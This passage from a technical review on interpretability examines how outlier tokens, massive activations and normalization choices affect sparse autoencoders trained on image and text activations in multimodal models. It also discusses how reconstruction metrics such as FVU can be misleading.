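| Molmo2-8B | 100% | 27,449 | 6 | 16 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 2% | 13,487 | 6 | 43 |
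| Pixtral-12B | 99.7% | 23,130 | 2 | 2 |

These results contradict the earlier account in several ways. Image spikes aren't universal, and even LLaVA-1.5-7B, on which much of the earlier work relied, doesn't quite meet the original definition. In nine of the ten models with image spikes, the image spike appears at a much later layer than the text spike. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the training data for an SAE on layer 10 would include the text spike but no image spike of this kind, while the data for one on layer 20 would include both.

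LLaVA-1.5-7B still has outliers that matter for an SAE. On 294 of the 300 photographs, its highest ratio was between 500 and 1,000. If an ordinary token has 4,096 roughly Gaussian entries, a token with one entry at 600 times the median has about 40 times the squared length. At a ratio of 10,000, it has about 11,000 times the squared length, as much as all the ordinary tokens in 43 images at 256 tokens each. The definition's cutoff of 1,000 has no special meaning for the training loss, so an SAE's developer should look at the squared lengths.

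### How an image token comes to spike

The layer that writes an image spike contains a feed-forward step with an unusually strong response to one input direction. Let $h(u)$ be that step's hidden units for an input direction $u$, $w_d$ the weights that connect them to dimension $d$ of the residual stream, and $s_d$ the sign of the spike. Ngnawé and colleagues search for the direction that produces the largest output:

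$$t = \arg\max_{\lVert u \rVert = 1} \; s_d\, w_d^{\top} h(u)$$

They call $t$ the trigger. In most of the spiking models, the token about to spike is clearly better aligned with $t$ than the others. Its median cosine similarity with $t$ ranges from 0.08 to 0.62, while 99% of the other tokens stay below 0.05. Removing each image token's component along $t$ from the feed-forward step's input eliminated spikes in six models and reduced them by 45% to 81% in the other four. Removing a random direction had no effect. This is good evidence that alignment with the trigger causes the spike.

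Text spikes form differently, in that almost any sufficiently short vector at the first position becomes massive in most of the models, whatever its direction. The image spike also depends on the text spike. When Ngnawé and colleagues stopped the future spike token from attending to the text spike token, they prevented the image spike on at least 75% of images in nine of the models.

The text-only backbone already contains the layer where massive activations arise and the trigger for them, but multimodal training determines whether image tokens activate that trigger. Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B and Molmo2-8B all build on Qwen3-8B, but their image tokens produce massive activations on 13%, 62% and 100% of images, respectively. We therefore can't predict how many outliers an SAE's training data will contain from the backbone alone.

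Which token will spike can be partly predicted before the backbone runs. Ngnawé and colleagues measure how far each image token extends along the average direction of all the other tokens in the image. Spikes form mainly on the tokens that extend least, which have the least in common with the rest of the image. In nine models, the lowest tenth of tokens contained the spike token in 43% to 97% of spiking images. This narrows the location better than looking for background does, since background covers 60% to 75% of the tokens. As a filter for training data, it would still be wasteful, because catching 95% of spike tokens means discarding 28% of the others in the median model.

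Flagging tokens after the spike forms is more reliable, but the flags don't transfer well between runs. In Ngnawé and colleagues' tests, noise, blur and similar changes to the image created 3,152 spikes, removed 476, and often moved a spike to another token. Switching between two software implementations of attention changed whether a spike appeared in up to 35 of 200 forward passes. SAE developers should therefore compute the flags from the same activations they train on. The study covers only single images placed before the text, so spikes may behave differently in video or in prompts with several images.

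### Drop, clip, keep or separate

The simplest option is to drop the outlier tokens from the training data. Position alone doesn't identify all of them, even among text tokens. LLaMA-2-7B has a second one at the first full stop or line break. With a Qwen3-4B backbone, the marker that opens a chat turn doesn't spike when it comes first, but the token after it does. For spikes that the language model produces on image tokens, filtering out tokens with $\Psi \geq 1{,}000$ removes less than 1% of the data. Tokens that already have large norms when they leave the encoder need a separate norm check, because their largest values may be in other dimensions.

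An SAE trained without these tokens will reconstruct them badly. This matters when researchers replace a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions to see whether the model still works. If the reconstruction loses the text spike, the model could break down, as LLaMA-2-7B did when its massive activations were set to zero. The test would have to keep the original vectors for the dropped tokens, and the dictionary would not account for them.

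Clipping keeps the token but caps its largest entries. In nine of the ten spiking models, the spike accounts for roughly 95% or more of the token's squared length, but capping that one dimension may not remove all of the excess. In one token from Qwen3-VL-8B, the spike reached 7,008 and the median entry was 4.6, so capping only the spike would leave the next-largest entry at 436. For Molmo2-8B's three large tokens from the encoder, the cap would have to cover thousands of dimensions.

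Clipping also discards the size of the spike, which later layers may depend on. One remedy is to store the removed amount and add it back after reconstruction. Ngnawé and colleagues describe a similar method for compressing language models, which clamps the spikes and restores their effect with precomputed vectors. It largely preserves the model's performance.

Keeping the tokens unchanged loses no information, and a single feature can represent most of a spike because nearly all of it lies along one direction. But it hurts reconstruction of the other tokens. Under the Gaussian assumption above, a 1% error on a spike at 10,000 times the median adds about as much to the loss as completely failing to reconstruct an ordinary token, so the optimizer will keep refining the spike long after this stops being useful. With BatchTopK, a token with a very large norm may also use active features that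 would otherwise go to ordinary tokens. Rescaling each token reduces both problems, but it also shrinks everything else in the spike token.

A separate dictionary for outliers avoids this competition, but it would have few training examples. InternVL3.5-8B produces outlier tokens on 62% of images, usually just one per image, so 50,000 images would yield roughly 31,000 to 50,000 outlier vectors, compared with more than 12 million ordinary ones. Using two dictionaries also makes it harder to tell whether an outlier and an ordinary token represent the same thing.

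### Do outlier tokens carry information about the whole image?

Luo and colleagues argue that high-norm tokens from the vision encoder hold more than constants, so dropping or clipping them may lose useful information. They ran image tokens through LLaVA's backbone without letting them exchange information, then read off the words the model would predict from each. For 300 pictures of cats, the high-norm tokens were strongly associated with "cat", and other image tokens much less so. In a test on 600 image–question pairs, models given only these few tokens as visual input performed strongly on simple images, where a summary of the scene often suffices. But removing the tokens improved answers to questions about local detail in complex images.

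Two results seem to suggest the opposite. *See What You Are Told* found that hiding its flagged tokens from the text had little effect on LLaVA-1.5's performance, while hiding the same number of random image tokens reduced it significantly. Sun and colleagues studied versions of DINOv2 with registers, extra tokens that take over the role of the high-norm patches. When they replaced every register's vector in every layer with its average over 10,000 images, ImageNet classification accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points.

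Neither result refutes Luo and colleagues. The masking test selected tokens by dimensions 1415 and 2533, so it mainly removed outliers that arise in the language model. Outliers from the vision encoder are large in other dimensions. The register test shows that a vision encoder can classify images with constant registers, but it doesn't measure what a language model gets from high-norm patches when the encoder has no registers. The most likely interpretation is that LLaVA-1.5 needs the outliers from its vision encoder but works almost as well without those that arise in its language model.

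The first half of that reading holds for most of the models in Ngnawé and colleagues' study. Suppressing spikes left the answers of eight models almost unchanged, but Molmo2-8B gave the same caption for only 53% of images and Pixtral-12B for only 13%. Removing a random direction instead preserved 88% and 63% of their captions, respectively. The changed captions weren't necessarily worse, and Pixtral's scores rose. Still, an SAE that ignores the spikes in these two models would miss something that affects what they write.

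### A test of separate dictionaries in DINOv2

In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs only on outlier tokens from DINOv2-small, a vision-only encoder. The experiment shows how an SAE handles outlier tokens by themselves, but not how they interact with text tokens in a shared dictionary.

They collected layer-8 activations on ImageNet images from a standard DINOv2-small and from a version with registers. They trained two SAEs on the standard model's activations, one on all tokens and one on only the 2.37% of patches with the largest norms. They trained two more on the register version's activations, one on all tokens and one on only the registers. They divided each set of activations by its own root-mean-square norm, so differences in scale can't explain the results. The methods section describes a ReLU autoencoder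 with an L1 penalty, but the results chart labels every run as TopK with six active features.

The SAE trained on all tokens of the register version had the highest explained variance, 0.809. Cosine similarity between activation and reconstruction was highest for the SAE trained on all tokens of the standard model, but only about 0.63 for the two specialized SAEs, so roughly 40% of a typical activation's squared length lay along the direction of its reconstruction in those two. Nearly all features stayed alive in every run.

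These figures don't show that a shared dictionary handles outliers better, because about 98% of patches in the standard model's full set are ordinary and outliers barely affect its average score. Comparing the full SAE with the specialized SAE on the same outlier tokens would be more informative. The specialized SAEs may also have done worse because they had fewer distinct examples, or because six active features were too few for these tokens.

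The features give some evidence that outliers don't summarize the image. Varma and colleagues had a vision-language model describe the patches that activated each feature most. Outlier features mostly matched background and texture, while register features more often matched objects and other high-level concepts. Switching off the five most active outlier features lowered the similarity of the model's representations by only 0.31%, compared with 48.17% for register features. The register result is only weak evidence about those five features, though, because switching off the five least active register features lowered similarity by 47.05%.

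The selection rule is another reason for caution, because taking the top 2.37% of tokens by norm always returns some tokens, even if none are extreme. Varma and colleagues note that earlier work saw high-norm artifacts emerge as DINOv2 models grew to the largest sizes, but their own results come from the small model. Some of their outliers may therefore be the upper end of an ordinary range of norms, and their texture features may not resemble what the high-norm tokens of LLaVA's much larger CLIP encoder contain.

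## How does normalization change what the autoencoder fits?

Researchers often normalize activations before training an SAE, rescaling them and sometimes shifting them. In text-only work, this mostly makes hyperparameters easier to set. On a mixture of image and text tokens, normalization also affects how much of the dictionary goes to each modality, because squared error grows with the square of a vector's length.

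The basic effects follow from the loss function by simple algebra. The derivations assume that features don't overlap and that training finds the best solution, so they predict the direction of an effect better than its size in a trained SAE.

### Each modality's share of the loss

For each modality, let $p$ be its share of the training tokens and $V$ its variance, the mean squared distance of its tokens from their own average. By the definition of FVU, the average squared error on those tokens is $V \times \mathrm{FVU}$. With $I$ for image and $T$ for text, the reconstruction loss per token is

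$$\mathcal{L} = p_I V_I\,\mathrm{FVU}_I + p_T V_T\,\mathrm{FVU}_T$$

and the image tokens' share of it is

$$S_I = \frac{p_I V_I\,\mathrm{FVU}_I}{p_I V_I\,\mathrm{FVU}_I + p_T V_T\,\mathrm{FVU}_T}$$

Suppose there are nine image tokens for every text token, and the image activations have ten times the norm, so their variance is 100 times as large. If the SAE leaves the same fraction of variance unexplained in both modalities, image tokens account for 99.9% of the loss. If the norms were equal, they would account for 90%.

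The loss favors image tokens even more than these percentages indicate. In this example, if an SAE that reconstructs text perfectly stopped reconstructing it altogether, a fall of 0.11 percentage points in the image FVU would offset the increase in loss. Whether training makes this trade depends on how scarce features are. A wide dictionary may run out of useful image features, and then a text feature becomes the best way to lower the loss further.

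The formula uses variance, which can be much smaller than the mean squared norm. A modality's mean squared norm is its variance plus the squared length of its mean vector. For tokens of equal length $n$ with average pairwise cosine similarity $\rho$, the variance is about $(1-\rho)\,n^2$. If image tokens were ten times as long as text tokens, and $\rho$ were 0.6 for image tokens and 0.2 for text tokens, the ratio of their variances would be 50, while the ratio of their squared norms would be 100.

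A few very long tokens push the ratio the other way. At the input to LLaVA-1.5's backbone, Li and colleagues measured an average image-token norm 37 times the average text-token norm. Squaring that ratio gives about 1,400, but the image norms vary so much that their mean square is more than 3,000 times the square of the average text norm. To find the loss shares, one should therefore compute the variances directly instead of squaring a ratio of average norms.

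The SAE's decoder bias is a single vector, so it can absorb only one average. If image and text tokens have different averages, the bias settles near the image average, because image tokens account for most of the tokens and most of the total squared length. At least one feature then has to represent the offset on text tokens, which under a sparsity limit leaves fewer active features to represent everything else about those tokens.

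### Shrinkage under an L1 penalty

The L1 penalty creates a second imbalance. Take a feature whose decoder column has length one and whose true strength on a token is $a$. If no other feature overlaps with it, the SAE chooses the activation $z$ that minimizes

$$(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $z = a - \lambda/2$, or zero if $a$ is below $\lambda/2$. The penalty subtracts the same amount from every active feature, whatever its size.

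With $\lambda = 1$, the autoencoder reconstructs a text feature of size 1 as 0.5, a 50% loss, and an image feature of size 10 as 9.5, a 5% loss. The squared error is 0.25 in both cases, which is 25% of the text feature's squared size and 0.25% of the image feature's.

Tokens with large norms also activate more features. If a text token contains a component of size 0.4, it falls below the cutoff of 0.5 and the SAE leaves it out. If an image token contains the same component at ten times the scale, its size is 4, so the SAE keeps it but shrinks it to 3.5. The penalty therefore enforces stricter sparsity on tokens with small norms, although it is meant to set one level for the whole dataset.

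One published result fits this prediction. In *SAE-V*, Lou, Li and colleagues (2025) trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on several multimodal models. On LLaVA-NeXT-7B, an SAE trained on text averaged 94.5 active features, and one trained on documents that mix images and text averaged 192.5. They suggest that image tokens account for the extra features. Greater length could explain the increase, but so could richer content or differences between the two SAEs' dictionaries.

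Lou and colleagues found the opposite for Chameleon-7B, a model that converts images into tokens with an image tokenizer. The text-trained SAE averaged 24,758 active features and the multimodal one only 50. They attribute this to image tokens, which were absent from the text-trained SAE's training data. Scale could also contribute. A ReLU feature usually has a negative bias that keeps it inactive on weak inputs, and multiplying the input by ten activates the same features as dividing that bias by ten. But neither explanation fits Anole-7B, a variant of Chameleon, where the text-trained SAE averaged only 62 active features.

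A published value of $\lambda$ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the activations and whether the software sums or averages the squared error over dimensions. Rajaram and colleagues used $\lambda = 5$ on activations with 4,096 dimensions and describe their reconstruction term as mean squared error. The derivation gives a shrinkage of 2.5 per feature if their code sums over dimensions, and 4,096 times as much, about 10,000, if it averages.

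### How TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU respond to length

TopK has no penalty, so it avoids L1 shrinkage, and it keeps the same number of features on every token. If the encoder had no biases, multiplying a token $x$ by $s > 0$ would multiply the encoder's output by $s$ without changing the order of its entries, so TopK would select the same features. Biases can change that order. Ranking the entries of $W_{\text{enc}}(sx) + b$ is equivalent to ranking those of $W_{\text{enc}}x + b/s$, so a bias has less effect on which features are selected when the token has a large norm.

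The selection thus barely depends on activation length, but the loss still does, so image tokens dominate the squared error that trains the encoder and decoder. The auxiliary loss for dead features has the same bias, because the largest reconstruction errors come from tokens with long activations. Many revived features will therefore probably become image features.

BatchTopK also makes tokens compete directly for active features. Suppose that the $r$-th largest activation is $1/r$ on a text token and $10/r$ on an image token. With nine image tokens per text token and an average of 50 active features per token, the batch-wide cutoff is 0.18. An image token then gets about 55 features, a tenth more than the average, and a text token gets between five and six, almost nine-tenths less.

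BatchTopK produces this allocation because it minimizes total squared error, but the allocation is poor for interpreting both modalities. The fixed threshold that replaces the batch rule at inference has the same effect.

JumpReLU does not shrink active features, but length still affects which features fire. Its penalty adds $\lambda$ to the loss for each active feature, and leaving out a feature of size $a$ adds $a^2$ to the squared error, so keeping the feature lowers the loss only if $a > \sqrt{\lambda}$. With the activation sizes from the BatchTopK example, a token that is ten times as long still gets ten times as many features. The thresholds are also fixed after training, so a published JumpReLU autoencoder works properly only on activations of the scale it was trained on.

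*When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, by Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), introduces S²AE, a TopK autoencoder with extra penalties that encourage features to follow coherent image regions. It computes these penalties on binary values that record only whether a feature fired. This is meant to make the penalties independent of activation size and reduce shrinkage.

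A binary value has no useful gradient, so the method passes the penalty's gradient straight through to the original activation. The penalty still pushes each active feature's activations down, but the strength of the push now depends on how many patches and regions the feature fires on, and no longer on how strongly it fires. Some shrinkage should therefore remain, and, as with L1, it should reduce strong activations by a smaller fraction than weak ones.

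Equal lengths alone don't guarantee that both modalities use the same features. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on normalized embeddings of whole images and captions. They still found features that fired almost only on images or only on text, even though the features' directions hardly distinguished the two. They attribute this to the cutoff, which one modality passes more often if it produces slightly higher values for a feature.

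A small difference in averages can make a feature fire much more often on images than on text. Suppose a feature's values are normally distributed with the same standard deviation in each modality, and the image average is half a standard deviation above the text average. Someone guessing the modality from this value would be right about 60% of the time. But if the cutoff for firing is three standard deviations above the image average, the feature fires on 0.135% of image inputs and 0.023% of text inputs, a ratio of almost six to one.

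### Choosing a normalization

The table lists the main normalization options. The third column applies the loss-share formula to the earlier example, with nine image tokens per text token, a tenfold difference in vector length and equal FVU in both modalities. It also assumes that both modalities' vectors are equally spread out relative to their length.

| Scheme | What the SAE trains on | Image share of the loss | How to recover the original scale |
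|---|---|---|---|
| None | $x$ | 99.9% | Not needed |
| One scalar for the dataset | $y = x/s$ | 99.9% | $\hat{x} = s\,\hat{y}$ |
| Centring and unit norm per token | $y = (x-c)/\lVert x-c\rVert_2$ | 90% | $\hat{x} = c + \lVert x-c\rVert_2\,\hat{y}$ |
| One mean and scalar per modality | $y = (x-\mu_m)/s_m$ | 90% | $\hat{x} = \mu_m + s_m\,\hat{y}$ |
| Standardization per dimension | $y_d = (x_d-\mu_d)/\sigma_d$ | 99.9% | $\hat{x}_d = \mu_d + \sigma_d\,\hat{y}_d$ |
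| Error divided by squared norm | $x$, with loss $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2/\lVert x\rVert_2^2$ | 90% | Not needed |

**Scaling the whole dataset by one scalar** puts different layers and models on a common scale, so one learning rate, $\lambda$ or threshold can work for several of them. It loses no information, but it doesn't remove the norm gap.

The scalar is usually chosen to fix the mean squared norm, but massive activations can distort this average. Suppose one of an image's 256 tokens has 11,000 times the squared norm of the others, as estimated earlier for a large spike. The mean squared norm is then 44 times that of an ordinary token, so scaling leaves the ordinary tokens 6.6 times shorter than intended. An L1 penalty tuned on other data would shrink their features by 6.6 times the expected fraction. Using the median norm instead avoids the problem.

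**Unit norm per token** scales every token's activation vector to the same length, which removes the effect of length from both the loss and the penalty. An L1 penalty then shrinks a feature by the same fraction in an image token and a text token if the feature makes up the same fraction of each.

But normalization also discards the length of each token's activation vector, so the SAE receives the same input for two vectors that differ only in length. Features that encode length would therefore have to come from something other than the normalized activations. Length still matters in the backbone, where it affects how far later updates turn the vector.

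Massive activations also remain a problem, since a spike that accounts for 95% of a token's squared length still does so after normalization.

If $c$ is the average over all tokens, centring in this scheme can make all text tokens point in almost the same direction. Suppose the image average has norm 20, a text token has norm 1, and there are nine image tokens for every text token. Then $c$ has a norm of about 18, and subtracting it turns each text token into a vector of length about 18 that points away from the image average. After division by the norm, the differences between text tokens account for about 0.3% of their squared length. Subtracting the mean of each token's own entries, as LayerNorm does, avoids this, as does using a separate average for each modality.

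Normalizing with **one mean and scalar per modality** gives image and text activations equal variance but preserves differences in length among tokens of the same modality. Each modality's share of the loss then depends only on its token count and its fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). Varma and colleagues did something similar with DINOv2, scaling each group of tokens separately but not subtracting means.

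This scheme removes the overall difference in length between the modalities and, if it also subtracts each modality's mean, the difference between their averages. A feature for "this token comes from an image" would then have little left to represent. The scheme also requires a modality label for every token, during and after training. Image patches are easy to label, but someone has to decide how to treat the special markers around an image.

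Outliers distort the loss more when image and text have separate scalars than when they share one. In the example with one extreme token per 256-token image, that token contains 98% of the image variance. Scaling the image variance to match the text variance therefore shrinks the ordinary image tokens so much that, in a nine-to-one mixture of image and text tokens, they account for only about 2% of the total loss. Text accounts for 10%, and the outliers account for the rest. Text tokens also have massive activations, so both scalars should be computed from medians or from data without outliers.

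**Standardization per dimension** is the only one of these schemes that acts directly on a massive dimension. Suppose one token in 256 has a value of 7,000 in some dimension and the others have values around 5. The standard deviation in that dimension is about 440, so standardization reduces the 7,000 to about 16. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, an ordinary standardized token has a squared length of about 4,096, and the large value adds only 16², or 256.

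Standardizing each dimension doesn't remove the norm gap if image tokens have larger magnitudes than text tokens in every dimension, because it divides both by the same number. Standardization also changes the angles between vectors and gives low-variance dimensions as much weight as any other. If a low-variance dimension contains mostly noise, the SAE will use some of its features to reconstruct that noise.

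Undoing the standardization also magnifies errors in the massive dimension. An error of 0.1 on the standardized scale becomes 44 in the original activation. For an ordinary token with a value around 5 in that dimension, an error that large would create a moderate spike in the reconstruction.

**Dividing each token's squared error by its squared norm** changes the loss but not the activations, so the reconstruction doesn't need to be converted back to the original scale. Each token then contributes its relative squared error to the loss. Without biases, a TopK autoencoder trained this way is equivalent to one trained on unit-norm tokens. The denominator needs a small constant because tokens with very small norms could otherwise dominate the loss.

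With an L1 penalty, this scheme can reverse the original bias. For a token of norm $n$, minimizing

$$\frac{(a-z)^2}{n^2} + \lambda z$$

gives $z = a - \lambda n^2/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, a text feature of size 1 on a token of norm 1 still loses half its strength. An image feature of size 10 on a token of norm 10 would lose 50, so it never fires. Dividing the penalty by $n$ as well fixes this: the shrinkage becomes $\lambda n/2$, which is the same fraction for both.

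The other SAE types need adjustments too. BatchTopK still compares raw activations, so tokens with large norms get more active features at the expense of tokens with small norms, unless the method divides each activation by its token's norm before selecting which features stay active. With JumpReLU, the best threshold for a token becomes proportional to the token's norm, but each feature has only one threshold for all tokens.

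A milder option is to leave out the square and minimize $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2$. In the example above, this reduces the image share only from 99.9% to 98.9%. It helps much more with outliers, since a token with 11,000 times the squared length of an ordinary one would count about 105 times as much at equal relative error, instead of 11,000 times. Liao and colleagues print their loss in this form but also call it mean squared error, so the missing square may be a typo.

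For a mixed dictionary in the backbone, scaling each modality by one robust scalar and using TopK looks like the safest starting point. The scalar corrects the difference in variance between modalities without erasing differences in norm within each one, and TopK stops tokens with large norms from taking active features from those with small norms. This is a judgement based on the derivations. Testing it would require training the same SAE on the same tokens under several normalization schemes, converting the results back to the original scale, and comparing image and text reconstruction separately.

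### Returning to the model's own scale

Researchers have to undo the normalization before they put an SAE's reconstruction back into the model. If $y = x/s$, they can build this step into the SAE by multiplying the encoder bias, the decoder bias and any thresholds by $s$ and leaving both weight matrices unchanged. The SAE then takes in and reconstructs the model's original activations, and its feature activations are $s$ times as large. The same method works with one scalar per modality, but it requires two sets of biases and thresholds.

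Released files don't always show whether an SAE expects raw or scaled activations. The model card for *MMDiff*, a collection of SAEs for comparing multimodal models with their text-only versions, lists two weight matrices, two biases and the thresholds in each PaliGemma 2 file, but no scaling constant. The SAE may therefore expect raw activations, or the scaling may happen elsewhere in the code. A quick check is to run the SAE on a few hundred text tokens and see whether L0 and FVU look reasonable.

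Scaling each token to unit norm removes the original vector's length, which the SAE doesn't produce but which is needed to undo the scaling. Multiplying the reconstruction by the true length gives the model information that no feature represents. This makes the SAE look somewhat better than it is in a test of whether the dictionary preserves what the model needs. Repeating the test with the average length for each modality would show how much the result depends on the true length.

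Errors in length can matter even though the backbone rescales each vector before using it. An update of length 10 at right angles to a text-token vector of norm 50 turns the vector by 11 degrees. If L1 shrinkage has halved the vector's length, the same update turns it by 22 degrees, and every later layer receives a vector that points in the wrong direction.

This could contribute to a result from Rajaram and colleagues. Their model lost little accuracy on visual questions when SAE reconstructions replaced only the image tokens, but fell almost to chance when reconstructions replaced the text tokens too. Shrinkage and the loss share both predict worse reconstruction of text. Rajaram and colleagues offer a different explanation, which is that the SAE was trained mostly on captions while the test used multiple-choice questions. A lost text spike could have a similar effect.

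Scale also matters for steering, where researchers set a feature to a chosen value to change the model's output. *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) sets a feature in LLaVA-NeXT to 50 and applies such changes to all tokens. If the decoder column has length one, this adds a vector of length 50 wherever the feature was inactive, which is half the length of a token with norm 100 but 5% of the length of a token with norm 1,000. In a model whose image tokens have much larger norms than its text tokens, the same setting can therefore change the text tokens drastically and the image tokens very little.

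Comparisons between features have the same weakness. Papadimitriou and colleagues describe a feature by the share of its average activation that comes from images, with 0.5 meaning equal use. This measure is sensible on their normalized embeddings. But on raw backbone tokens, if image tokens have ten times the norm of text tokens, a feature whose activation is the same fraction of the norm in both modalities would score 0.91 and look like an image feature.

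Lou and colleagues used SAE activations to decide which patches of an image to keep. They ranked patches by scores such as the number of active features or the sum of the activations, and the best rankings retained nearly 70% classification accuracy with a quarter of the patches. Both the number and the sum should increase with a patch's norm under an L1-trained SAE. Their comparison with random patches can't separate the effect of norm from the contribution of the features themselves, so a comparison with patches ranked by norm alone is needed to measure that contribution.

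### What published multimodal SAEs did

Four of the five works in the table train on image and text tokens inside a multimodal model. None of these four describes a normalization step in its SAE training.

| Work | Activations | SAE and sparsity setting | Normalization stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajaram and colleagues | LLaVA-NeXT-7B, layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 | ReLU with L1, $\lambda = 5$ | None; recipe follows Anthropic's work on Claude |
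| Zhang and colleagues | LLaVA-NeXT-8B, layer 25 | TopK, $k = 256$ | None in the main text; settings follow Gao and colleagues |
| Lou and colleagues | LLaVA-NeXT-7B, Chameleon-7B and Anole-7B | ReLU with L1 | None in the method description |
| Liao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, layers 5, 10, 15 and 20 | TopK, $k = 256$, with region penalties | None |
| Papadimitriou and colleagues | Whole-image and whole-caption embeddings from four models | BatchTopK | Embeddings normalized to lie within the unit ball |

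The activations may have been normalized even if a paper doesn't mention it. Rajaram and colleagues say they adopted an existing architecture and training process "with no major changes", and Zhang and colleagues say they used the same TopK settings as an earlier paper. Either team could have inherited a normalization step from its source or from shared software. But a normalization step designed for text wouldn't necessarily correct a difference between modalities. For example, scaling all activations by a single scalar would leave the relative difference unchanged.

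Lou and colleagues released more detail about their hyperparameters than the others. The table that accompanies *SAE-V* (2025) gives the batch size, learning rate, number of steps and rules for detecting dead features, but has no entry for activation scaling. It lists an "LR coefficient" of 5, which may be a mislabeled L1 coefficient, since the learning rate is listed separately as 0.00005. If so, it equals the $\lambda$ of Rajaram and colleagues, but the two penalties are comparable only if the activations have the same scale.

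According to the same page, only around 30,000 features were active in training, although the dictionaries had 65,536 or 131,072. Poor scaling is one possible cause, because under an L1 penalty a component that never exceeds $\lambda/2$ on any token produces no active feature. Limited variety in the data or weak measures against dead features could have the same result.

Papadimitriou and colleagues describe their normalization most explicitly, but it is unclear whether they scaled each embedding to length one or shrank all the embeddings by a single scalar to fit in the unit ball. Both are possible because the unit ball contains all vectors of length one or less, but only the first removes differences in length.

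The comparison of SAE types also depends on normalization. On 600,000 embeddings, BatchTopK achieved a slightly better balance of reconstruction and sparsity than TopK and JumpReLU. If every embedding had the same norm, none could gain active features at another's expense just by having a larger norm. BatchTopK's small advantage may not carry over to raw backbone tokens, where it would allocate more active features to images.

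## How can reconstruction of image tokens be measured fairly?

SAE papers often report a single FVU or explained variance for all tokens tested. Both scores are based on ratios of squared lengths, so the tokens with the largest norms dominate them, as they do an unnormalized training loss. An SAE can therefore score well while reconstructing most image tokens badly.

### How one token can decide the score

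Suppose a test set has 1,000 tokens whose average is close to zero. Of these, 999 have norm 10, and one, perhaps a token with a massive activation, has norm 1,000. The SAE reconstructs the long token perfectly but explains only half the variance of the others. Its explained variance is

$$1 - \frac{999 \times 0.5 \times 10^2}{999 \times 10^2 + 1000^2} \approx 0.955$$

The long token accounts for 91% of the total variance, so an SAE that reconstructed it perfectly and output zero for every other token would score 91%. If the long token's norm were 2,250, the SAE in the example would score above 99% without reconstructing the ordinary tokens any better. The score can also be misleadingly low. An SAE that reconstructed the 999 ordinary tokens perfectly and output zero for the long one would score 9%.

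The order of averaging also affects the score. Computing each token's relative error before averaging over tokens gives the SAE in the example a score of about 50% instead of 95.5%. If a paper reports "explained variance" without a formula, readers can't tell which method it used.

Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, provide data for checking whether this effect occurs in real models, though only in vision encoders. They trained BatchTopK SAEs on patch vectors from 12 encoders and measured FVU on all patches and on outliers alone, defining outliers by a norm threshold for each encoder. The table shows four of the 12. The last column is 1 minus the squared cosine similarity, which is the smallest squared error, as a share of the token's squared length, that a reconstruction with that similarity can have.

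| Encoder | FVU, all patches | FVU, outliers | Average cosine similarity, all patches | Squared length missed at that similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-L/14-336px | 0.115 | 0.028 | 0.913 | 17% |
| DINOv2-B | 0.039 | 0.001 | 0.911 | 17% |
| SigLIP2-B | 0.030 | 0.001 | 0.948 | 10% |
| DeiT3-B | 0.215 | 0.101 | 0.900 | 19% |

The overall FVU is less than a quarter of the value in the last column for DINOv2-B, and less than a third for SigLIP2-B. It couldn't be far below that value if all patches had the same norm. In these two encoders, the SAE must therefore be reconstructing long vectors much better than typical ones, and the long vectors must be weighted heavily in the score. DeiT3-B shows no such discrepancy.

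Ro and colleagues don't give an FVU for the ordinary patches alone. One could calculate it from the outliers' share of the total variance, $s$, if all the sums use the same mean:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{ordinary}} = \frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{all}} - s\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{outliers}}}{1-s}$$

If outliers accounted for three-quarters of the variance in DINOv2-B, for example, the ordinary patches would have an FVU of about 0.15, four times the overall figure.

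The variance that dominates the score may also matter little for how the vectors are used. Ro and colleagues divided each SAE's features into stable and unstable groups by how far their activation maps moved when the image crop shifted by one patch. Outlier tokens mostly activated the unstable features. In DINOv2-B, removing the unstable features slightly raised a segmentation score, from 25.3 to 26.1, while removing the stable ones lowered it to 15.5. The comparison isn't quite even, because the stable group was two to six times as large as the unstable one in the three CLIP models and may have been larger in DINOv2-B too. But a reconstruction score that mainly reflects outliers could easily miss the loss of features that segmentation needs.

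### Scoring each group of tokens separately

The simplest remedy is to compute FVU separately for ordinary image tokens and ordinary text tokens at every layer, and to report outliers on their own.

The denominator of each FVU has to use the mean of its own token group. A pooled mean lies between the image tokens and the text tokens, so an SAE can get a lower FVU merely by encoding which modality a token belongs to.

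In the earlier nine-to-one mixture, the image average has norm 20 and the pooled mean has norm 18. If the text tokens have norm 1 and average to about zero, the squared distance from the pooled mean to a text token is about 325. An SAE that reconstructed every text token as the text average would have a squared error of about 1. Its explained variance on text would be 99.7% if the denominator used the pooled mean, but zero if it used the text mean.

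For outlier tokens, dividing the squared error by the squared norm is more informative than dividing it by the variance, because some outliers hardly vary. The standard deviation of LLaMA-2-7B's largest massive activation is only about 5.5% of its mean. An SAE that reconstructed this value with an error of just 5% would therefore have an FVU of about 0.8 in that dimension.

Outliers should be identified from the activations under test rather than from a fixed list of patch positions. Ro and colleagues found that shifting the crop by a single patch moved CLIP's outliers to different parts of the image.

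Another detail of the formula can hide an error. Varma and colleagues define explained variance as

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x-\hat{x})}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}$$

A score based on the variance of the error subtracts the average error before squaring. If an SAE's output were wrong by the same vector on every token, this score would be a perfect 1, while the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) would count the full error. The difference matters more when results are split by modality, because an SAE whose bias is close to the image average could make a nearly constant error on text tokens.

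An average over layers can also hide poor reconstruction in one layer. For the SAEs that Naghashyar and colleagues trained on full sequences, FVU averaged 0.032 across layers but reached 0.123 in the worst one.

### Cosine similarity, L0 and dead features

Cosine similarity weights every token equally, whatever its norm, so it complements FVU. It can't detect shrinkage, because halving a reconstruction leaves its direction unchanged.

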